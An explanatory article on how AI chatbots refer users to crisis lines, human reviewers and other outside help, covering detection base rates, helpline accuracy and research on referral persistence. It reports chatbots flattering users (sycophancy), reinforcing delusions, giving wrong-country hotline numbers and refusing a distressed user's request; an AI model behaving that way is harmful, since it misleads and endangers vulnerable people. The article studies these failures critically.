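# Bringing third parties into conversations with AI chatbots: crisis referrals, human review, second opinions and source links

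## What a third party adds to a conversation with a chatbot

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use chatbots for work and homework, and some talk to them about a marriage, a symptom or a bad night. Anthropic reported in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that people sought such guidance in roughly 6% of a million sampled conversations with its chatbot, Claude.

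A conversation with a chatbot has two participants, and usually nobody else sees it. A third party is any person, service, AI model or document that someone brings in from outside, such as a sister, a nurse, another company's model or a page on a hospital's website. It can also be a crisis line, which is a phone, text or chat service whose trained staff help people in acute distress, such as 988 in the United States. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that OpenAI described changes to ChatGPT in August 2025, amid press coverage of teenage suicides. The changes included pointing users to crisis lines and sending some conversations to human reviewers.

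### Why a two-party conversation can go wrong unnoticed

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured it on disputes that outsiders had already judged. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers also had 800 people each discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were, people given an agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point higher than those given a less agreeable one. They were also less willing to make amends and trusted their chatbot more.

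In a study that *Science* later published, more than 2,400 participants judged agreeable and less agreeable chatbots objective at the same rate, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Participants mostly could not tell from the conversation itself that a chatbot was flattering them, which makes it harder to rely on users to notice flattery and correct for it.

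Newer models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026), a September test of eight models over 390 scenarios, found failure rates for sycophancy from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. When told to put accuracy first, all eight models failed more often on a separate set of 110 scenarios where some validation was the right response. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate there rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Test scenarios are not a sample of ordinary use, however. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in only 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

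Agreement does not always mislead people, either. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people economic and social decisions to make, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some talked to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the person's leaning. Yet on average, the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A more sycophantic version weakened that effect but did not reverse it. This is probably because the replies contained useful information as well as flattery. A quarrel with a spouse is a harder case, because the chatbot has only one side of the story and little information of its own to add.

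A plain chatbot can also only reply. It cannot examine anyone, prescribe a drug or stay with someone overnight. Newer systems can search the web or send messages if a developer has given them the tools, but a person still has to receive those messages and act on them.

Often nobody else sees a person's conversation with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a British emergency department. She was sleepless and confused, had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. After her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The case shows that a conversation can go on for months before anyone else reads it. It can't show what made her ill, because it is a single case and she also had a low fever.

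Sometimes a third party reading the conversation would find nothing alarming. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) points to compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which can develop without any overtly unsafe message. Human listeners provide a crude safeguard because they get tired or irritated and leave. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) note in *Characterizing the spiral* that a chatbot may carry on indefinitely.

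### The feedback account, and how much of it is evidence

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to combine these weaknesses into one mechanism. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. With a chatbot, a user voices a suspicion, for instance that colleagues left him out of lunch on purpose. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable, partly because its training rewarded replies that human raters liked, and raters like agreement. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, so the user becomes more certain. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so the user's firmer words make the chatbot's next answer firmer too.

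They tested this loop using 300 ten-turn conversations between copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no human users. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy scored each message for paranoia. The chatbot's score on one turn predicted the user's score on the next, and vice versa. This shows that the loop can occur when a language model plays both parts and some of the chatbots are instructed to reinforce paranoia, but it is fairly weak evidence about people. Dohnány and colleagues, who published the final version in *Nature Mental Health* in March 2026, present the work as a proposal, call many aspects of it speculative, and say they do not know how common the dynamic is.

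Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, collected 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to mark the messages that endorsed a delusion, then compared two statistical models of what drove those messages. One let the user and chatbot influence each other. The other removed the chatbot's influence on the user, as if the chatbot only echoed delusions the user already had. The two-way model fitted far better. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker and lasted longer.

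Averaged over the conversations, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. A delusional message from the chatbot roughly tripled the odds that it would send another.

This evidence does not establish causation. A worsening illness could shape both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and the participants came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. An experiment would provide stronger evidence, but it would be unethical to induce delusions in order to run one.

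Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre and found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of them and to set off new ones in three. The search could find only cases that a clinician had recorded, so the true number may be much higher. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object to the label "AI psychosis" because it groups an old illness that got worse with symptoms that a chatbot may have triggered, and these may need different treatment.

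Good experiments support the claims that chatbots agree too readily and that their agreement can shift how people judge their own conduct. The claim that the loop also makes people ill is still a hypothesis, supported by suggestive logs.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed passages from such logs to newer models, which did better than the chatbots in the original conversations. But when the researchers included another 350 earlier messages before a passage, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. If a long transcript influences the next reply in this way, a helper who hasn't been part of the conversation has an advantage over the chatbot.

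### What each kind of third party supplies

A crisis line or a relative provides human contact. A crisis line worker can hear a caller's voice shake, and a relative can drive over. A clinician provides judgment and, as a licensed professional, is accountable for bad decisions in a way that software is not. Designers use the term "clinician in the loop" when a clinician checks, approves or takes over what the chatbot does.

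A second opinion is an answer to the same question from another source, here usually a different AI model, which the user or the software can compare with the first. Its value depends on the two models getting different questions wrong, but they often get the same ones wrong, a tendency known as correlated errors. A source link lets the user open the document and check whether it supports the chatbot's claim. These kinds of help are poor substitutes for one another, since a link can't keep someone company at night and a crisis line volunteer may not know whether two drugs interact.

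When the third party is a person, the designs also differ in who makes the connection. A referral is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. In a cold referral, the user receives contact details and has to make contact themselves, as when a chatbot displays the number 988 for the user to dial. According to *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, most prominent AI companies already use measures of this kind.

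A warm handoff connects the user directly to the next helper and tells that helper why the user is coming. The practice comes from health care. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Optimizing Handoffs for In-person and Virtual Services* (2023) recommends a live transition, in person or online, with the client, the current provider and the new one all present. A chatbot might do this by opening a chat with a counsellor, passing on a short summary and staying until the counsellor answers.

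Human escalation passes a conversation, or an alert about it, to a person who can act on it. For example, OpenAI has people review conversations that indicate a risk of physical harm. The user doesn't have to do anything to start the review, which makes escalation useful for someone who would never call a helpline, but also more intrusive.

### Five steps from need to help

Every one of these designs depends on the same chain of events:

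1. Someone or something detects that the user needs a third party.
2. The chatbot or its operator offers one.
3. The user accepts.
4. The user and the third party make contact.
5. The contact helps.

A test based only on the chatbot's replies covers at most the first two steps. Morrin argues that evaluators should also find out whether the person engaged with support, as crisis services do.

The first four steps determine how many people a design reaches:

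people reached = people in need × share detected × share offered × share accepting × share getting through

Each share counts only the people who passed the previous step. Suppose that 1,000 users need a crisis line, and assume, for illustration, that the software detects 80% of them, the chatbot offers the line to 90% of those, 10% of those accept, and 80% of those get through. The software then detects 800 people, the chatbot offers the line to 720, 72 accept, and about 58 reach someone. Detection misses 200 people, but 648 don't accept the offer.

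| Change to the assumed rates | Calculation | People reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 58 |
| Perfect detection | 1,000 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 72 |
| Perfect detection, offering and connection | 1,000 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.1 × 1.0 | 100 |
| Acceptance doubled to 20% | 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 115 |

Doubling acceptance does more than perfecting the other three steps together, because a rate of 80% can grow by at most a quarter, while a rate of 10% can grow tenfold. If acceptance were already at 70%, improving detection would look much more worthwhile. Which step to improve therefore depends on the real rates, above all on uptake, the share of people offered a third party who then contact or consult it. In the example, uptake is 8%.

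It is plausible that few users will accept a referral. Partnership on AI lists, as one of the difficulties companies face, that some users do not want to be referred to a human and would rather keep talking to the AI. One response is barrier reduction, which means asking why someone is reluctant to seek help and addressing that worry. A person who fears that calling a crisis line will bring the police needs a different answer from one who thinks the line is for people worse off.

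In practice the steps interact, though the formula treats them as if a designer could adjust one without changing the others. A more sensitive detector will probably pick up people with milder troubles, who may be less inclined to accept. It may also raise more false alarms by flagging cases that don't need a third party. The formula leaves these out because it starts from people in need. The steps also differ between designs. Human escalation can skip the user's acceptance, though this weakens consent. A source link that appears under every answer needs no detection, and its effect depends on whether the user opens and reads it.

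The formula counts the people reached, so it leaves out the fifth step, whether the contact helps them. If the contact helps half of the 58, the design has helped 29 people in 1,000, though a company that counted only its chatbot's offers would report 720.

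## Deciding when to bring someone in

Companies haven't agreed on how to detect when a user needs a third party. Partnership on AI lists identifying suicidal thoughts and self-harm among the issues on which the industry isn't aligned. Detection is difficult partly because very different people can type the same words. A request for help with a farewell letter might come from someone planning to die, a novelist or an employee leaving her job.

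Developers have four main ways to tell these people apart, often used together. They can train the chatbot to detect distress. They can run a separate classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, over the same conversation. They can have the software ask the user directly. They can also have human moderators read the cases where the software's score is uncertain.

### How Koko combined them in 2017

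Koko was an app on which people posted short descriptions of stressful situations and other users helped them see things differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, describe how it picked out people in crisis in August and September 2017, five years before ChatGPT existed. Morris was a co-founder of the company. The process had four steps:

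1. Classifiers read each post and labelled it "crisis" or "not crisis" in an average of 44 milliseconds. A crisis meant a possible risk of serious, imminent physical harm, whether from the person's own actions or from an abuser. Each crisis label came with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score was above 0.95, the software accepted the label automatically. Otherwise three trained moderators judged the post independently, which took 77 seconds on average.
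3. Koko immediately messaged the author of a crisis post, asked what was troubling them most, and let them say that they weren't in crisis.
4. People who reported a serious concern such as suicidal thoughts or self-injury answered further questions about those thoughts, current plans and past attempts. As soon as an answer indicated high risk, the questions stopped and crisis resources appeared.

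Of 29,304 people who posted, the system identified 1,580 as being in crisis. About two-thirds of them (65.5%) agreed. The rest split almost evenly between those who said the label was wrong and those who said they had been writing about someone else. A classifier would struggle to tell from a short post whether people are writing about themselves or someone else, but asking them one question can clear it up.

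People don't always answer truthfully, though. Of the people who denied being in crisis, said the label was wrong, and later answered a follow-up survey, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service. Some had probably denied a real crisis, perhaps because they feared a visit from the police.

The researchers also compared the classifiers' labels with those of trained human coders on a sample of about 10,000 posts. The classifiers flagged 64% of real crises (their sensitivity) and correctly left 98% of other posts unflagged (their specificity). The moderators seem to have seen only posts that the classifiers had already labelled as crises. If so, they could remove false alarms but not recover the 36% of crises the classifiers missed.

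Current chatbots have an advantage here because the model that holds the conversation can also recognise risk. Anthropic trains Claude to respond to distress and point people towards human support, and on Claude.ai it also runs a separate classifier that triggers a banner with helpline details.

The best evidence for this kind of overlap comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, most of them Slingshot employees, used a language model to screen 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians then read the conversations that the language model had flagged but Ash's live classifier had not, and confirmed 80 missed cases. In 77 of those, the chatbot had given the user crisis resources anyway. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts.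 Later messages in that code did not trigger the classifier, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy (2025), so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

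Suppose that a detector with the accuracy of Koko's classifiers checked each of 800 million users once. It would correctly flag 64% of the 1.2 million, or 768,000 people, and miss 432,000. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the other 798.8 million, which is about 16 million people. Fewer than 5% of its alarms would be right. In general:

share of alarms that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

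Yet when Jaroszewski and colleagues tested Koko's classifiers, 90% of the alarms were right. The difference arises because crises were far more common in the test. Their figures are consistent only if roughly a sixth of the test posts were crises, over 100 times the rate among ChatGPT's users. At that 0.15% rate, a detector with Koko's sensitivity could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 users not in crisis if half of its alarms were to be right.

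This is an illustration and doesn't measure ChatGPT's actual safeguards. Koko's rates applied to single posts, while OpenAI's figure counts people over a week. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of messages, with independent errors, 64% of users who were not at risk would set off at least one false alarm over 50 messages. But Koko's ordinary posts came from people describing something stressful, and those are much harder to tell from a crisis than a request to fix a spreadsheet. The true share of correct alarms could be well above or below 5%.

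Newer detectors do better. Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The clinicians found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six, all of which the judge had flagged. The judge had also flagged five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%, so six of its 11 alarms were correct. If the prevalence were 0.15%, the same rates would mean that about 15% of alarms were correct. This estimate is rough because there were so few cases, and the uncertainty in the specificity alone gives a range of about 7% to 33%. These rates are for the judge used in the audit, not the classifier that runs during conversations.

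Adding a second check helps more than modestly improving the first. If a follow-up to the Koko-like detector keeps 90% of the true alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones, the share of correct alarms rises to 30%, but the follow-up misses another 77,000 people.

| Detector, applied to 800 million users | True alarms | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koko's 2017 classifiers | 768,000 | 432,000 | 16.0 million | 4.6% |
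| The judge in the Ash audit | 1,200,000 | 0 | 6.7 million | 15% |
| Koko's classifiers plus an assumed second check | 691,000 | 509,000 | 1.6 million | 30% |

If the second check is another model, however, it may add less because the two models may tend to make the same mistakes. Asking the user directly is better in this respect because the answer is new information. Human reviewers can also help, but they can't review every alarm. At one minute each, the 16.7 million alarms in the Koko example would occupy about 7,000 full-time staff.

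### Setting a threshold for each action

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a true alarm and *H* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

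A helpline banner shown to the wrong person is a small nuisance. If showing it to the right person does 100 times as much good as the nuisance does harm, the threshold is about 1%. The Koko-like detector meets that threshold easily, even with 21 false alarms for every true one. A police visit to the wrong person can frighten or humiliate them, or lead to a needless hospital admission. If a justified visit does only twice as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the threshold is 33%, and none of the detectors in the table reaches it. These values are invented and people will disagree about them, but almost any plausible values put the threshold for a police visit far above the one for a banner.

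Companies broadly follow this logic in practice. Anthropic shows its banner even when a user is working on fiction centred on suicide, and its detection systems also look for users who want to help someone else in distress. The company has chosen a low threshold for an unintrusive step, so showing the banner to a novelist is not really a mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more intrusive step, an alert to a person the user has nominated, which involves trained reviewers as well as automated systems.

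Even a small intervention, such as showing a helpline banner, has drawbacks. People who keep seeing irrelevant banners will probably stop reading them, and someone who mentions a friend's death may feel brushed off. The benefit *B* is also smaller if few people use the helpline they are shown. Asking the user a question is often a better response to a weak signal than showing a banner, because the answer can show whether anything more is needed.

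Thresholds can also be too high, and no setting prevents both missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

### Why detecting distress is easier than predicting suicide

Recognising that someone is expressing suicidal thoughts now is a different task from predicting whether they will later attempt suicide. Prediction is still inaccurate, even with more data. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms, which mostly used health records, predicted no better than the questionnaires and rating scales that clinicians had used for decades.

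The base rate is again a large part of the reason. Spittal and colleagues considered an algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag people who go on to die by suicide or harm themselves as people who don't, which is slightly better than the average for the algorithms they reviewed. About one person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide in a year. Among the people the algorithm flags, about one in 1,000 would, so 99.9% of the alarms would be wrong. Among patients recently discharged after treatment for self-harm, 2% die by suicide within a year, and 83% of the alarms would still be wrong.

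A low score isn't very reassuring either. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, so between about a fifth and half of the people who later died or needed hospital treatment for self-harm had been rated low risk. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm instead of ranking patients by risk.

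This is a good argument against a chatbot that calculates a user's chance of dying and withholds help below some cut-off, but a much weaker one against offering help to people who say they are suicidal. Someone who has suicidal thoughts but would never act on them is a false positive for a prediction algorithm, yet may still want to talk to somebody.

### How well chatbots recognise risk

Recent chatbots recognise most open expressions of danger. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 invented cases and asked how soon the person needed care. Each case was one long message containing all the relevant facts. The chatbots rated 5.5% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, always choosing care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In these cases, they often noticed a severe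 decline but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason not to call it an emergency.

Of all wrong ratings, 97.1% were too urgent. The errors partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, which made their confidence ratings nearly useless. Koko's design uses a confidence score to decide which cases a human should read. A similar system that relied on a chatbot's own rating would have sent none of those 23 cases to a reviewer. Developers would need another measure of uncertainty, such as whether the model's answers agree when it is run several times.

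All five models audited in *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) dealt poorly with ambiguous or indirect signs of risk, though several handled explicit disclosures reliably. Two, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, very rarely gave harmful replies. The audit used 2,046 single messages from public mental-health datasets, and another model graded the replies. Because the messages came without any history and some of the models were small or already dated, the audit is better evidence of a shared weakness than of how today's best chatbots behave.

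Tests with longer conversations had similar results. Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for advice on such conversations, had clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and a separate test on eating disorders. Axios reports in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* that the six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk but missed subtler clues, especially when users presented disordered eating as fitness or discipline.

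A practical task can also hide distress. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. Axios reported in *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the requested text, so a test that only checked for a helpline number would count them as successes.

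Chatbots have similar trouble when risk builds up gradually. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios that unfolded over several turns, up from 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. However, Anthropic later found some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the model's instructions on Claude.ai.

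Some warning signs are recognizable only in light of an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. In tests spanning several conversations, the update improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, but this relative figure does not show how many cases the model still misses. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors that could carry over into a later conversation.

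A chatbot can also recognise danger while the product around it fails to show a banner. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool for health questions, in January 2026. In February, Ramaswamy and colleagues published an independent test of it in *Nature Medicine*, using 60 scenarios under 16 sets of conditions, for 960 responses. The tool was supposed to show an alert directing users at high risk of suicide to 988. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that these alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves.

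The same study drew more attention for its finding on physical emergencies. The tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The emergency figure is less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% is based on variations of four scenarios, all about asthma or a complication of diabetes. When they gave those four scenarios to six other models, the models underrated the urgency 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50% of the time when answering in ordinary prose. In all the prose failures, the model had told the person to get care the same day.

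That criticism doesn't apply to the missing alerts, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health. But the evidence on alerts is narrow, since only three of the study's 30 pairs of scenarios concerned mental health. Still, a banner has so little downside that there is no good reason to withhold it from someone who has just described a plan.

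## Offering a crisis line

A developer that wants its chatbot to offer a crisis line has to work out where the user is and choose a service they can reach. The number 988 works in the United States and Canada but not in the United Kingdom, where a caller would need a British service such as the Samaritans. The developer also has to decide how to display the service and what the chatbot writes around it.

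### From a flagged message to a phone number

A chatbot can write a crisis line's number into its reply, or the app can display it separately. ChatGPT does both. OpenAI trains the model to refer people to 988 in the United States, the Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and the online directory Find A Helpline elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the app may also show a small message such as "Help is available" when its systems detect signs of distress in what the user types or on a web page open in Atlas, the company's browser. Users can reach a local helpline from the app with one click.

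After the Claude.ai banner described earlier appears, it doesn't reappear for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Besides helplines, the banner can offer a safety plan, which gives people who won't call anyone something else to do. The plan is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make one's surroundings safer. Koko, now a non-profit, provides the planning tool, which takes about five minutes and asks for no name or account.

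ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that Google has also hired, supplies the helplines in both apps. It continually checks a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). When an AI company's software detects a possible crisis, it sends the user to ThroughLine, which matches them with a nearby service run by people. ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* lists 24 crisis topics, from suicide and eating disorders to scams. Developers can put a ready-made panel in their app, link to a hosted page or use ThroughLine's data directly.

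Most of the work of providing such a list is keeping it accurate. ThroughLine claims in *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* that half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. The company sells an alternative, which is some reason to doubt the figure, but the problem is real. Language models are especially prone to it because they can repeat a phone number from old training text long after the line has closed.

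A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) tells the model not to suggest the helpline of NEDA, an American eating-disorder charity, because the line has been permanently disconnected. A developer can't list every disconnected helpline in a system prompt. In Futurism's tests, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus often suggested a suicide hotline but frequently gave wrong numbers.

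These are all cold referrals, meaning that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes the conversation to the helpline. This protects the user's privacy, but someone who has just spent an hour explaining their situation to a chatbot has to explain it again to a stranger. OpenAI suggests an opening line for nervous callers: "I've never done this before. Can you help?"

Anthropic instructs Claude not to make categorical promises about whether a helpline will keep a call confidential or involve the authorities, because practice varies. If someone describes a bad experience with crisis services, Claude should acknowledge it and still offer resources, without agreeing that all future help will go the same way. If someone asks a purely factual question about suicide, Claude should offer to help find support but list services only if the user asks.

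### When the number is wrong

In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (The Verge, December 2025), Hart, writing from London, describes telling several chatbots that he was struggling and having thoughts of hurting himself, and asking them for a crisis line. Only ChatGPT and Gemini gave him correct local services on the first try. They also gave suitable numbers for other countries when he used a VPN to make his device appear to be there.

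Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek pointed him to American crisis lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Grok declined to engage but directed him to an international suicide-prevention association. Meta AI repeatedly refused his request, then gave him resources for Florida when he left out the mention of self-harm. Meta called this a technical glitch, and his original request worked when he tried it again. Replika, a companion app, answered his disclosure with a cheerful remark about its own name and gave British numbers only when he repeated the request.

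Missing location data explains only some of these wrong referrals. When Hart asked, the Meta and Anthropic chatbots could identify his location, yet they had still sent him to American services. Grok and DeepSeek said they had no access to his location. The experts he consulted thought that a chatbot without that access should ask where the user is before giving a number. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at a company that makes a student wellness app, warned that people in acute distress may lack the concentration to sort out a bad answer and may give up. She would show a few clickable local options, with a choice of text, phone or chat.

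In a second test, the mental-health app Ash still gave the American number in its reply, while a new pop-up beside the reply offered the right British services. The number a model produces from memory can differ from the one in a maintained directory, so a developer should have the model take its numbers from the directory.

Hart was one reporter using one wording, and several companies have changed their products since, but a larger test in 2025 had found the same fault. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues sent a series of increasingly alarming messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health. They rated none of the responses adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. *AI in Mental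 Health Crisis*, published by the researchers' own institution, Wroclaw Medical University, describes getting the correct emergency number as the biggest problem.

### What chatbots do after a refusal

People often decline a referral, so a chatbot's second response may matter as much as its first. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide*, tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. They ran 150 scripted conversations with each, or 2,550 in all. Every conversation had three phases:

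1. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intent to act.
2. Once a reply contained a referral, the user declined it, beginning with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times.
3. The user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

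A language model checked each reply for a referral, meaning any suggestion to contact a person or service or to be near someone. Even a passing mention of 988 counted. Persistence, which ranged from 0 to 10, was the number of the user's refusals after which the chatbot was still making referrals.

Every conversation in the audit included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource. The audit doesn't show whether chatbots still give numbers for the wrong country, because the researchers sent every request from Virginia and did not report checking numbers against a user's country.

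The chatbots differed widely in whether they kept referring users after the first refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average persistence, at 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, at 9.94. Eight chatbots stopped referring at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

The table lists seven of the chatbots in order of persistence. The second and last columns are percentages of conversations, and the columns between them are percentages of replies to a refusal.

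| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 34.0% |
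| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 96.7% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

A low persistence score doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot stopped referring the user for good. The refusal phase ended at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that paused for one turn scored the same as one that never raised the matter again. The last column helps to distinguish the two. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped at the first refusal almost every time, but in 76% of conversations it referred the user again during a later chat about the Middle Ages. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.3%.

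The same caution applies to the finding about newer models. Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less after a refusal in all five pairs. Average persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs, slightly in the Gemini pair, and by very little in the two Claude pairs, which started near zero. It is less clear whether newer versions also make fewer referrals later in the conversation. The share of conversations with a later referral fell in three pairs but rose in the other two, including from 58.7% to 76.0% between Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

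Chatbots that kept offering referrals for longer were less likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for two countries. When the user declined, Claude asked about safety in its next message and said "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", but gave no referral.

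The severity of the disclosure made little difference to how long chatbots kept referring the user. They persisted for an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.27 after a statement of intent. Severity made more difference later in the conversation, when they referred the user again in 40.0% of conversations with a passive wish and 68.4% of those with a statement of intent.

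The chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. The most persistent chatbots count for more in that figure because they produced up to ten such replies per conversation, but even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in only 12.2% of its replies to a refusal. The measure may be a little unfair to the chatbots, since some of the scripted refusals already gave a reason, such as that talking to someone else wouldn't fix the problem. A reply could address that reason without asking a question.

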